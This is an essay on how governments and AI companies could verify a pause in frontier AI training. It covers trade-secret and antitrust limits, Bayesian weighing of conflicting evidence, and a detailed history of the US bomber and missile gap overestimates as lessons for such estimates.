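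They may be most useful in a pause because they concern current activity. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If Birch claimed to have stopped but kept collecting millions of answers suited to training, Alder would have good reason to doubt the claim. The method would fail against a developer that didn't need Alder's answers or hid its accounts better.

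American trade-secret law prohibits a company from obtaining secrets by theft, bribery or deception, or by persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality, but it allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. Alder may therefore hire a researcher from Birch and benefit from that person's general skills. But if Alder asked the researcher whether Birch was still training, the answer could well be a trade secret.

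Competition law allows a company to study its rivals on its own, but section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts may hold exchanges of sensitive information against the competitors involved. Companies in a pause would be agreeing to limit what they develop and would want detailed evidence of one another's plans, so they would probably need government approval or a legal exemption. They could reduce the risk by giving their information to an independent auditor, who would tell the others only whether each company had complied.

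### Open societies and the risk of theft

Nearly all of the leaks, resignations and inside assessments described here concern American companies, and Chinese analysts can read about them for free. In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that American laboratories also have shockingly lax security, while Beijing faces fewer limits on watching its own citizens and can require companies to help it. Chinese models released with open weights only partly offset this American disadvantage, since they don't show whether a developer has paused.

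In a pause, this imbalance would make Washington more likely than Beijing to miss a violation. It could also make American promises more believable, since Beijing could expect a large American violation to leak. If Chinese leaders wanted the same trust from Washington, they might have to accept more inspection to make up for the silence of their own press and employees. Beijing could still misread the evidence from American leaks, because its analysts would have to sort through contradictory accounts and might suspect that some leaks were deliberate.

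Spying to verify a pause can also erase the lead that the pause was meant to preserve. Suppose Birch is eight months behind Alder and sends spies to find out whether Alder has stopped training, and they return with the weights of Alder's best model. Birch has caught up without doing any training of its own. It has technically kept its promise to stop training, but Alder would be unlikely to accept that.

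The date and scope of an order to stop are much safer to share than a training recipe, because they would barely help anyone build a model, while the recipe could save a competitor months. Governments could try to distinguish between these two kinds of information, much as non-interference clauses in arms treaties protect certain kinds of observation without permitting every kind of spying. But an intelligence agency whose spy could get both would be reluctant to pass up the recipe.

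## Combining the evidence into a probability

Suppose Alder and Birch have been in a pause for six months, and Alder's analysts have to judge whether Birch has stopped training. Birch hasn't released a model in that time. Its known data centers use as much power as before. An insider reports that training has continued. These observations conflict, and the analysts have to combine them into one probability.

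Bayes' rule is the standard way to do it. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1970 paper on the CIA's tests of the rule, uses the version that works with odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 60 percent means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

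The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border. If the army is twice as likely to do this when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged, even if it looks dramatic.

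### Has Birch paused?

Before looking at the evidence, Alder's analysts put the chance that Birch has paused at 60 percent. They then consider the observations one at a time.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a pause | Probability of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1.5 | 60% |
| No release for six months | 2 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Steady power use | 0.8 | 2.4 | 71% |
| Insider report of training | 0.25 | 0.6 | 38% |

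The ratios and the starting probability are invented, because nobody has observed enough AI pauses to measure them. An analyst still needs a reason for each number. The 0.8 makes sense if a developer that was still training would certainly keep its power use steady, while four in five paused developers would also keep it steady by giving their chips other work and the fifth would switch them off. The 0.25 makes sense if the insider had an 80 percent chance of reporting training when it was happening and a 20 percent chance of mistakenly reporting it when it wasn't.

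Other reasonable choices give quite different answers.

| Change to the calculation | Probability of a pause |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Start at 40 percent | 21% |
| Start at 80 percent | 62% |
| Treat six months of silence as fairly normal (ratio 1.2) | 26% |
| Trust the insider less (0.5) | 55% |
| Trust the insider more (0.1) | 19% |

The starting probability matters about as much as the insider does, but it is the estimate analysts have the least evidence for. Two governments could agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether Birch was cheating, because one distrusted Birch from the beginning.

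### Counting one insider twice

Now suppose two newspapers print the insider's story. The second article's ratio should be close to 1, because the newspaper would probably have run the same story whether or not Birch was training. If the analysts treat the articles as separate evidence, they apply the 0.25 ratio twice and wrongly lower the probability of a pause to 13 percent.

American agencies made this kind of mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Case Study: Iraq*, the presidential commission that investigated their errors found that daily reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they came from the same source. Nearly everything the agencies knew about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts need to trace every report to its origin before they give it a ratio.

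They also need to know where each report went, in case they have to withdraw it. The agencies already knew that another source was a fabricator, but that source's information still reached the main prewar estimate because nobody had recalled it. If Alder's insider turns out to be a fraud, removing the report restores the probability of a pause to 71 percent. If the analysts had counted the story twice and removed only one copy, the probability would be 38 percent because the other copy would still count as evidence.

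Even a modest chance of fraud weakens a report considerably. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the insider would allege training regardless of the truth. This raises the ratio from 0.25 to about 0.5 and the probability of a pause from 38 to 55 percent. Zlotnick warns that analysts tend to judge a report's accuracy by whether they already believe its conclusion. An analyst in 1962 who thought Moscow would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba might have dismissed refugees who had seen them.

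Evidence also weakens with age. An insider's account of training in May is good evidence about May, but Birch could have stopped in June. Zlotnick suggests that analysts either estimate in advance how fast a report will lose its value or periodically review old evidence.

He found warnings and threats particularly tricky. President Kennedy was more likely to warn Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba if missiles were already on their way, so an analyst applying the rule mechanically would count his warnings as evidence that missiles were coming. But Kennedy hoped the warnings would stop the shipments. If Alder threatens to resume training, its analysts should likewise ask how the threat will affect Birch.

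### What it means to find nothing

Bayes' rule also shows how much a failed search should change the probability. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Birch has a secret training site. Alder searches half the plausible places, with a 90 percent chance of spotting a site if there is one where it looks, and finds nothing.

If the site exists, the search had a 55 percent chance of missing it. If there is no site, the search was certain to find nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.55, and the probability of a secret site falls only to about 35 percent.

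Better cameras would hardly help, because even perfect detection in the same half would leave the figure at 33 percent. If Alder searched everywhere with its existing cameras, the figure would fall to 9 percent. The main weakness here is coverage, the share of plausible places that the observer has checked. An estimate should state its coverage, as the American estimate of Soviet missiles did in 1961.

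The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows why analysts shouldn't rule out an area just because it has been searched. After two years of failed searches, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, calculated where the wreck was likely to be from the crash data and the earlier failures. A new search found it within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that an earlier search for the aircraft's acoustic beacons had apparently passed over the site. If the searchers had treated that area as certainly empty, they would have missed the wreck again.

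Birch can choose where to put a secret site, so the search differs from one for a wreck. If Birch knows roughly where Alder is looking, there might be an 80 percent chance that any secret site is in the half Alder isn't searching. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of a secret site only from 50 to 45 percent.

The 90 percent detection rate is also generous for small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that observers could find most data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents that aren't deliberately concealed, because they need large water-cooled plants that are unusual for buildings of their size. Many sites of 1,000 use ordinary-looking air cooling, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container. The 10,000 figure rests on one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But active concealment could hide even sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

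Splitting a run among many small sites gives the cheater more chances to be caught. Suppose Birch uses 20 sites and Alder has a 10 percent chance of finding each. If those chances were independent, all 20 would escape detection only 12 percent of the time, and finding nothing would lower the probability of secret training from 50 to 11 percent. But the chances probably aren't independent. If Birch disguises every site the same way, an analyst fooled by one will be fooled by the rest, and finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 47 percent.

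### Rules for writing the estimate

The arithmetic covers only the explanations the analyst has thought of, so it can miss the right one. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. For Birch, the list might include a complete halt, a shift of chips from training to serving customers, continued training at known sites, and training somewhere else.

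New evidence can change the ratios of other evidence. If Alder learned that Birch had a long queue of customers, it would expect the chips to stay busy even in a genuine pause. Steady power use would then have a ratio close to 1, and the final probability of a pause would rise from 38 to 43 percent. Zlotnick describes the same effect before an invasion. If analysts already think that a big country is bullying its neighbor when its troops reach the border, the troops fit a bluff nearly as well as an attack, so they barely change the odds.

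Analysts should look for evidence that distinguishes between the hypotheses. In 2002 most American agencies concluded that Iraq wanted some high-strength aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. The commission found that the agencies had focused on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges and had effectively set aside evidence that they were better suited to rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. That reasoning violates Bayes' rule. If an admission by Birch would make cheating more likely, a denial has to make it less likely, at least slightly.

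The tubes also show why an estimate should distinguish "could" from "will". "Birch could resume training within a week" describes what Birch is able to do but gives no probability that it will. "Could" also protects the analyst, because no later event can prove the sentence wrong.

US intelligence agencies have had common rules on these matters since 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set them out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) and reapproved them in 2023. The rules require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, assess alternative explanations and tell readers when a judgment has changed. They also assign words to seven probability bands, including "very unlikely" for 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" for 20 to 45 percent and "likely" for 55 to 80 percent. On this scale, counting the insider twice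 would change a pause from "unlikely" to "very unlikely".

Analysts must keep that probability separate from their confidence, which describes how good the basis for the judgment is. A 50 percent estimate could follow months of close observation that produced evenly balanced evidence, or mean that nobody has looked. In the second case, one good report might change the estimate a lot, so the government should probably collect more before acting. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. According to NIU, the intelligence agencies' own university, the 2002 Iraq estimate used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether analysts properly express uncertainty.

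ODNI also wants readers told about significant disagreements between agencies. Suppose one agency believes the insider and puts the probability of a pause at 38 percent, while another rejects the report and puts it at 71 percent. A compromise of about 54 percent would match neither agency's view and would hide that they disagree only about whether to believe the insider, whom they could investigate further.

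### How accurate the forecasts have been

The most encouraging evidence comes from a Canadian government intelligence unit. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that the unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put the outcome on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. If anything, they were too cautious, and their forecasts of 75 percent would have been more accurate as 90 percent. But about 16 percent of the unit's forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to score. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found similar accuracy and caution in a larger set of forecasts.

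*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite in a survey of 1,894 security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time. Over two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved scores, but on average the officials who did the reading still scored worse than if they had always answered 50 percent.

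The two results can be reconciled because the Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by specialists, whereas the officials gave quick answers to survey questions on many subjects. A carefully prepared estimate of Birch's activity should be more like the Canadian forecasts, while a minister's reaction to a headline about an insider is probably more like the survey answers. If Alder's analysts suspect that they are overconfident too, they can move their ratios closer to 1. For example, taking the square root of all three raises the probability of a pause from 38 to 49 percent.

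Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they were asked about. He gave some officials a question and others its reverse, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the other way round. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but they came to 110. An agency may therefore lean toward a false alarm if it is asked only whether Birch is still training, and toward a miss if it is asked only whether Birch has stopped. Giving each question to a different team would be an easy way to check for this bias.

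Neither study tested judgments quite like these. Friedman summarizes a closer match, Nicholas Miller's review of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation. Those judgments were very overconfident at first and improved over time. Analysts of a pause may not get the same chance to learn, because they might never find out whether a secret site existed. Most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). An agency could start tracking its accuracy now on questions that will have clear answers within months, such as when Birch will release its next model or whether a new data center will be running by March.

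AI systems might provide a second opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. ForecastBench also doesn't test whether a model can spot a fabricated source or a rival's deception.

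### False precision

One objection is that the 38 percent figure looks scientific but comes from guesses. Critics at the CIA told Zlotnick and other supporters of the method that analysts would never agree on exact ratios, and that people who think in words struggle to express their beliefs as numbers. The supporters replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see.

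Vague wording can badly mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, military planners thought the plan had about a 30 percent chance of success, but their written advice to Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took as favorable. Using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent overconfidence either. When the officials in Friedman's study called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32 percent of the time.

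The objection is partly right, though. Nobody should report 37.5 percent, and a calculation can give weak evidence more authority than it deserves. Zlotnick conceded that better evidence would help more than any formal logic. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of later CIA trials, describes the results on the Middle East as less satisfying than those on two simpler problems. The rule works best on a narrow question with a few clear answers, and whether Birch has stopped training is closer to that than most questions intelligence agencies face.

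The probability is most useful for showing what the judgment depends on. Alder's analysts could write that Birch is unlikely to have paused, putting the probability that it has at about 40 percent, with a plausible range of 20 to 60. In another sentence, they would say that their confidence is low because the judgment depends heavily on one insider whose access nobody has confirmed. They would add that a second agency rejects the insider's account and puts the probability at about 70 percent. Alder would decide separately how low the probability must fall before it resumes training, based on the harm of resuming if Birch has paused and of staying paused if Birch has not.

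## How the United States overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles

American intelligence agencies twice overestimated Soviet forces between 1956 and 1960. In March 1956 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons, a new long-range jet bomber, by mid-1959, but it built fewer than 100 in all. In early 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961, but there were only four. Americans came to call these imagined Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap. The government has since declassified many of the estimates, so readers can follow the reasoning and see where it went wrong.

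Most of the figures come from National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services gave the president a joint judgment. An agency that disagreed could explain why in a footnote.

### The bomber gap

Foreigners rarely saw Soviet bombers except at air shows. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the bomber and missile gaps, about ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand at a 1955 display, then apparently flew past again in a different formation. Observers concluded that at least 20 were in service. Some of any air force's planes are always under repair, so analysts assumed there could be up to 40 in all.

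Other accounts give different numbers. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who dates the display to 13 July 1955 and says American attachés counted 28 Bisons, in groups of ten, nine and nine. He dates the inference that there might be as many as 40 to April 1954, when attachés watched 12 to 20 planes rehearse for May Day. He adds that nobody has ever confirmed that the same planes flew past twice. The CIA history places the display on Aviation Day in one passage and on May Day in another. The agencies' official figure for January 1956, about 40 Bisons, fits the CIA's version better than Fred Kaplan's, because doubling his count of 28, as he says the Air Force did, would have given 56.

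Air Force analysts forecast how many more Bisons would follow by studying the plant at Fili, in Moscow, where all of them were built. Attachés could watch new planes take off there, and German aerial photographs from the Second World War showed how big the plant was. The analysts assumed that it worked two shifts, that its workers would speed up with practice as American aircraft workers did, and that a second plant would open within a couple of years. These assumptions implied that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s.

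American studies of possible targets had separately suggested that Moscow would need about 500 bombers for the attack analysts believed it was planning. The agreement between this figure and the estimate of what a factory could produce gave false reassurance. The target studies relied on what Americans thought the Soviets wanted, and neither figure was evidence that anybody in Moscow had ordered 500 bombers.

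The agencies knew about this weakness. The foreword to the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956), a joint estimate, explains that its figures describe forces "which the USSR could acquire" and probably would. The agencies could not say with confidence that these were the forces "which it will have". But the conclusions, which begin on the same page, state that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union "will have some 400 BISON and 300 BEAR aircraft". (The Bear was a slower, propeller-driven bomber.) A president who skipped the foreword would not have known how doubtful the number was.

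The air show led analysts to count at most about 30 Bisons that didn't exist. Their more serious mistake was in the forecast they based on it, which assumed that the factory would build as many planes as it could. Going from 40 Bisons to 400 in three and a half years would have taken nearly nine new planes a month, and the Fili plant never built more than three or four a month.

### Tail numbers and U-2 photographs

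The first good evidence against the forecast came from economists at the CIA. The armed services were responsible for military intelligence, but the CIA was allowed to estimate Soviet military spending, so a team under Edward Proctor could study how many bombers the Soviet Union was buying. The team examined the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. The Air Force had assumed that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten, but the economists found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29.

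They concluded that the batches contained five planes, so production was about half what the Air Force thought. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. But if the plant had built planes in tens, about half of those photographed should have had the missing numbers. The chance that ten different planes photographed at random would include none of those numbers was about one in a thousand. Other markings showed when each plane was made. Planes 24 and 31 were made about as far apart in time as planes 22 and 24, which left no time to build the missing planes in between.

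Photographs from the U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, were also good evidence against a large Bison fleet. Its flights over the western Soviet Union in July 1956 covered nine bomber bases, and the CIA's historians later reported that none of them had any Bisons. That March, the agencies had listed about 25 home bases for long-range bombers, so the flights had covered a little over a third of them. There could still have been some Bisons at the other bases.

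By 1958 the agencies had largely corrected the estimate. They judged that the Soviet Union had built about 85 Bisons by that April and had practically stopped making them. The Bison's range was too short for a comfortable round trip to the United States, and Soviet missile development was progressing well. The agencies had also become more careful to distinguish what the Soviet Union could do from what it was likely to do. They wrote that it could have 500 or 600 heavy bombers and tanker aircraft by mid-1963 but would more likely have 200 or 300.

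### From bombers to missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 of its own by 1961.

Fred Kaplan thinks the repeated figure of 500 was no coincidence. In his account, the Air Force essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number, because nobody had given up the belief that Moscow wanted a force big enough to destroy America's. Even the CIA economists who had corrected the bomber count shared that belief. The agencies had no direct evidence for 500. The tail numbers had shown that the bomber forecast was wrong, but they hadn't led anyone to question the assumption about Soviet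 aims that made it seem plausible.

The first reason to doubt the new figure was a lack of tests. By August 1958, American radar in Turkey and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM test flights. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the agency must be missing some. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so a country about to deploy 100 ICBMs must have carried out more than six. An investigation found no sign of missed tests, and over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted that the forecast was wrong.

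In August 1959 a panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence. They had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then, but the actual total was 25. They concluded that the program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. They still expected the Soviets to deploy as many as 400 to 500 missiles, which they thought could be ready by late 1962.

### The estimates for mid-1961

The agencies then switched from counting missiles to counting launchers, since a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. The table shows how many launchers they expected or believed the Soviets to have in mid-1961. In the last estimate, every figure except the Air Force's is for September.

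| Estimate | Main figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1959 estimate, approved in February 1960 | 140 to 200 | Low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | No agreement; the CIA's figure fell between the services' | About 50 | About 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | No dissent | About 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | | |

The 1959 missile estimate repeated the mistake made about bombers. CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose study Bird and Bird also include, explain that the estimate's low end was based on the assumed output of one missile factory and its high end on that of two. The agencies hadn't yet confirmed any launch sites outside the test range.

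In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that the intelligence agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The change was sensible but looked suspicious, because a year earlier his predecessor had said that Moscow could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed, and Dulles faced an afternoon of hostile questioning.

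By August the agencies could no longer agree on a figure. Their estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, and its forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 ICBMs to 700. The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own and gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. Many at the CIA discounted the Navy's view because of this rivalry and because naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb. The Army's and Navy's motives justified checking their evidence but not ignoring it, and their numbers were the closest to the truth.

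The differences mattered because the number of launchers determined what kind of attack the Soviets could carry out. The agencies calculated that with about 50, the Soviets could hit each of the 25 largest American metropolitan areas. With about 100, a complete surprise attack might also cripple the air bases that the United States relied on to strike back, which would be impossible with four.

### Reading the same missing evidence in opposite ways

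The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, the joint estimate of June 1961, shows how experts with the same evidence arrived at such different totals. The agencies had investigated about 100 possible ICBM sites, rejected most of them, and were still considering about a dozen, none confirmed. This could mean either that the Soviets had deployed few missiles or that American coverage was too poor to find them.

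The main estimate of 50 to 100 was a compromise between these explanations. The agencies based it largely on their "sense of the tempo of the program" and on their judgment of how much they had probably missed.

Army and Navy intelligence thought the lack of evidence pointed to a lack of missiles. The Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds and could travel long distances only by rail, and its launch sites needed rail spurs, fuel stores and large assembly buildings. Construction on this scale would probably have attracted notice. Proctor and his deputy, Roland Inlow, had made a similar argument the year before, calculating from American experience that deploying 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers.

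The Air Force thought Soviet secrecy explained the lack of evidence. Its intelligence chief argued that the agencies couldn't expect to find more than a small part of the program. He believed 10 to 15 launch complexes were already operational in six areas, and he had about 20 more areas under study. If some of these turned out to be mistakes, he wrote, others would undoubtedly replace them. By that reasoning, ruling out suspected sites would never lower the total. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, even claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

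The State Department wanted the estimate to show policymakers both the largest Soviet force that the evidence allowed, which it put at 200 launchers, and the probable force, which it put at 75 to 125. Both figures were far too high, but printing them side by side with clear labels would have made it harder to mistake the largest possible force for the probable one.

### How the estimate fell to 10 to 25

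Three months later the agencies had cut the main figure by about four-fifths. Much of the new evidence came from Corona, the first American spy satellite. The U-2 flights had ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. That flight would probably have photographed one of its targets, Plesetsk, which the CIA history describes as the only operational Soviet ICBM base at the time. In August 1960 the first successful Corona mission brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp but covered far more ground, and by the summer of 1961 they were clear enough for analysts to identify launch complexes.

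Analysts also had to know what a Soviet ICBM base looked like. Nobody in the West had seen a working one, but analysts had photographs of the launch pads at the Tyuratam test range. The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, notes that the test-range installations closely resembled the sites in the field. The agencies could therefore recognize real sites, including two in places they had never suspected, and rule out many suspected places that had no launch complex.

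According to the same estimate, the agencies now had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. This makes it possible to test the Air Force's claim. If ten complexes had been operational, each with an even chance of appearing in the pictures, analysts should have seen about five, and the chance of seeing no more than one would have been about 1 percent. They could name only one complex that might already be operational, Plesetsk. This calculation assumes that the Soviets didn't deliberately put their bases where the satellites weren't looking. That is a reasonable assumption because a base took 18 to 24 months to build, so they must have chosen the site of any base that was operational by mid-1961 before the first Corona pictures existed.

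Test records helped explain why there were so few bases. In early 1961 the Soviets began testing more often than ever, but the missiles became less reliable, and only six of the first ten reached the target area. Analysts eventually worked out that the Soviets were testing a new missile. A hint had come in October 1960, when Moscow announced that the head of its missile forces had died in an air crash and an unusual number of planes flew to Tyuratam. The new missile had exploded during its first launch attempt, killing or injuring hundreds of people.

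Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a bluff and that the Soviet Union had practically no ICBMs ready, though it would have many in time. He was repeating what senior officers had told him. He also copied secret documents from the headquarters of the missile and artillery forces. In June the agencies put what appears to be his report in a footnote. Parkinson and Potter think that his word alone could not have settled the matter, but it supported what the photographs and tests were beginning to show.

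### The missiles the Soviets chose not to build

In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, written for President Kennedy, the CIA's acting director said that the June figure was probably too high (Cabell, 1961). That figure was based on the belief that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first ICBM. The CIA now thought that the Soviets could have deployed many more but had "deliberately elected" to build only a few and put their effort into a better missile.

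The Soviets had good reasons not to build many of their first intercontinental missile, which Western analysts called the SS-6. It burned a fuel mixture that had to stay extremely cold, so crews couldn't leave it in the missile for long, and each site needed a great deal of equipment. Its successor, the SS-7, was smaller and used fuel that could be stored. The Americans knew most of the SS-6's drawbacks well before September 1961, but they didn't think hard enough about whether the Soviets would want hundreds of these missiles.

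Parkinson and Potter partly excuse the mistake because the strongest evidence available was that the Soviets kept testing the SS-6. But the same rocket also launched Soviet satellites, and engineers would have kept improving it for that purpose even if the army wanted only a few missiles. The tests were therefore almost as likely if the Soviets planned a small missile force as if they planned a large one, so their likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1.

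The estimate of medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe but not the United States, held up well. In June the agencies put the number at about 250 to 300 launchers. In September, after firmly identifying about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads in photographs, they kept the same figure with more confidence. Their one notable mistake was to think the missiles were mobile, when most or all used fixed sites. The agencies were right that Moscow was building a large missile force, but most of it was aimed at Europe.

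The September estimate also accurately predicted 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, when there were 91. The Air Force had expected about 250, and the 1959 estimate had given 350 to 450. Forecasting was easier because bases took a long time to build, so any base ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction by the end of 1961.

The most worrying period for a pause may be the one when the Soviets deployed almost nothing. From mid-1960 until well into 1961 they had four launchers and added none. An analyst who knew the exact number could have concluded that they had stopped, when they were waiting for a better missile. Within two years they had more than 20 times as many launchers. If Birch trained no large models for a year because it was working on a new method, Alder might also wrongly conclude that Birch had stopped.

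### Boasts, an election and a build-up

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the overestimate. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. In November he said that one factory had made 250 ICBMs in a year. Penkovsky later explained that the boasts were meant to make Western governments plan as though the Soviet Union were already very strong. They worked for more than two years, including while Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin.

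President Eisenhower's critics used the missile gap against him. One of them, Senator Stuart Symington, was a former secretary of the Air Force who knew its figures but little of what the other agencies believed. Eisenhower had reason to be skeptical, since he had sent an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap and learned how many assumptions had gone into it. But he couldn't explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 campaign and won very narrowly. The issue may have helped him, though many other things could have decided so close a vote.

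In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defense secretary, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. When they published the remark, the White House disowned it. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a gap, reported the new figures on 25 September, four days after the agencies approved them. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, stated the government's position publicly, telling a business audience in Virginia that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used.

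Gilpatric's speech ended the bluff, but Khrushchev also learned from it that Washington knew how weak he was. Many historians think this was one of his reasons for sending medium-range missiles, of which he had plenty, to Cuba the following year. An accurate estimate can therefore also be dangerous. If Alder announced that Birch was much further behind than anyone had thought, Birch might decide it couldn't safely pause.

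By then the United States was building missiles quickly. Bird and Bird write that the country started or sped up about a dozen nuclear strike programs at once after Sputnik, and that it was probably ahead in ICBMs as early as 1959. Kennedy increased missile funding in March 1961. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and hundreds of missiles on submarines.

Historians disagree about how much of the American buildup the false estimate caused. McNamara gave it considerable weight in a 1967 speech. He said that the Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could build many, so the United States had prepared for the possibility that they would. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), puts more emphasis on domestic politics and on bargaining between the administration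 and the armed services. Fred Kaplan, whose account is closer to Ball's, describes how the Air Force used the estimates to justify forces it already wanted.

The order of events partly supports Ball. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen years after the September estimate, so a belief in hundreds of existing Soviet launchers can't explain that number. But the false estimate probably had a lasting effect by giving the programs an early start. By the time better intelligence arrived in 1961, they had factories, contracts and supporters in Congress, and canceling them would have been hard.

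### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several common inferences about AI have the same form as the ones that failed. The closest is inferring what a rival is doing from what it could do. Birch's chips limit how large a model it could train, just as the size of the Fili plant limited how many bombers it could build. To forecast from either limit, an analyst needs evidence of what the rival has decided to do.

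Visible products can mislead analysts, as the bombers at the air show did. If Birch released three models in a month, all three could be versions of one model, trained once and then adapted for different customers. An analyst might instead infer three large training runs and suppose that several more were in progress.

The assumption about aims is probably the hardest of these to correct. Americans who believed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy their nuclear forces interpreted the bomber evidence, and then the missile evidence, in light of that belief. An analyst who is sure that Beijing wants superintelligence as soon as possible could similarly treat every new data center as part of a race for it, and attribute any shortage of evidence to secrecy. Chinese analysts could just as easily interpret American companies' actions this way.

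Analysts forecast too many Soviet bombers partly because they relied on the practice of American aircraft factories. But they also learned from American missile programs how many tests and construction workers a big deployment would need. Analysts could likewise use one AI company's experience to help estimate what a rival's project would require, though the rival may not follow the same plan.

The comparison breaks down because an AI model's capability has no countable unit like the ICBM launcher. A launcher was large, stayed in one place and took well over a year to build, and twice as many launchers meant roughly twice as many missiles in a first attack. Birch can copy a trained model to every suitable data center it owns within hours, and the buildings will look the same as before. Data centers can be counted, but they are more like the missile factories than the launchers.

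The United States also had more time to correct its estimates of Soviet missiles. Almost four years passed between Sputnik and the September estimate, about six times Birch's original eight-month lag behind Alder. The Soviets deployed four launchers in that time.

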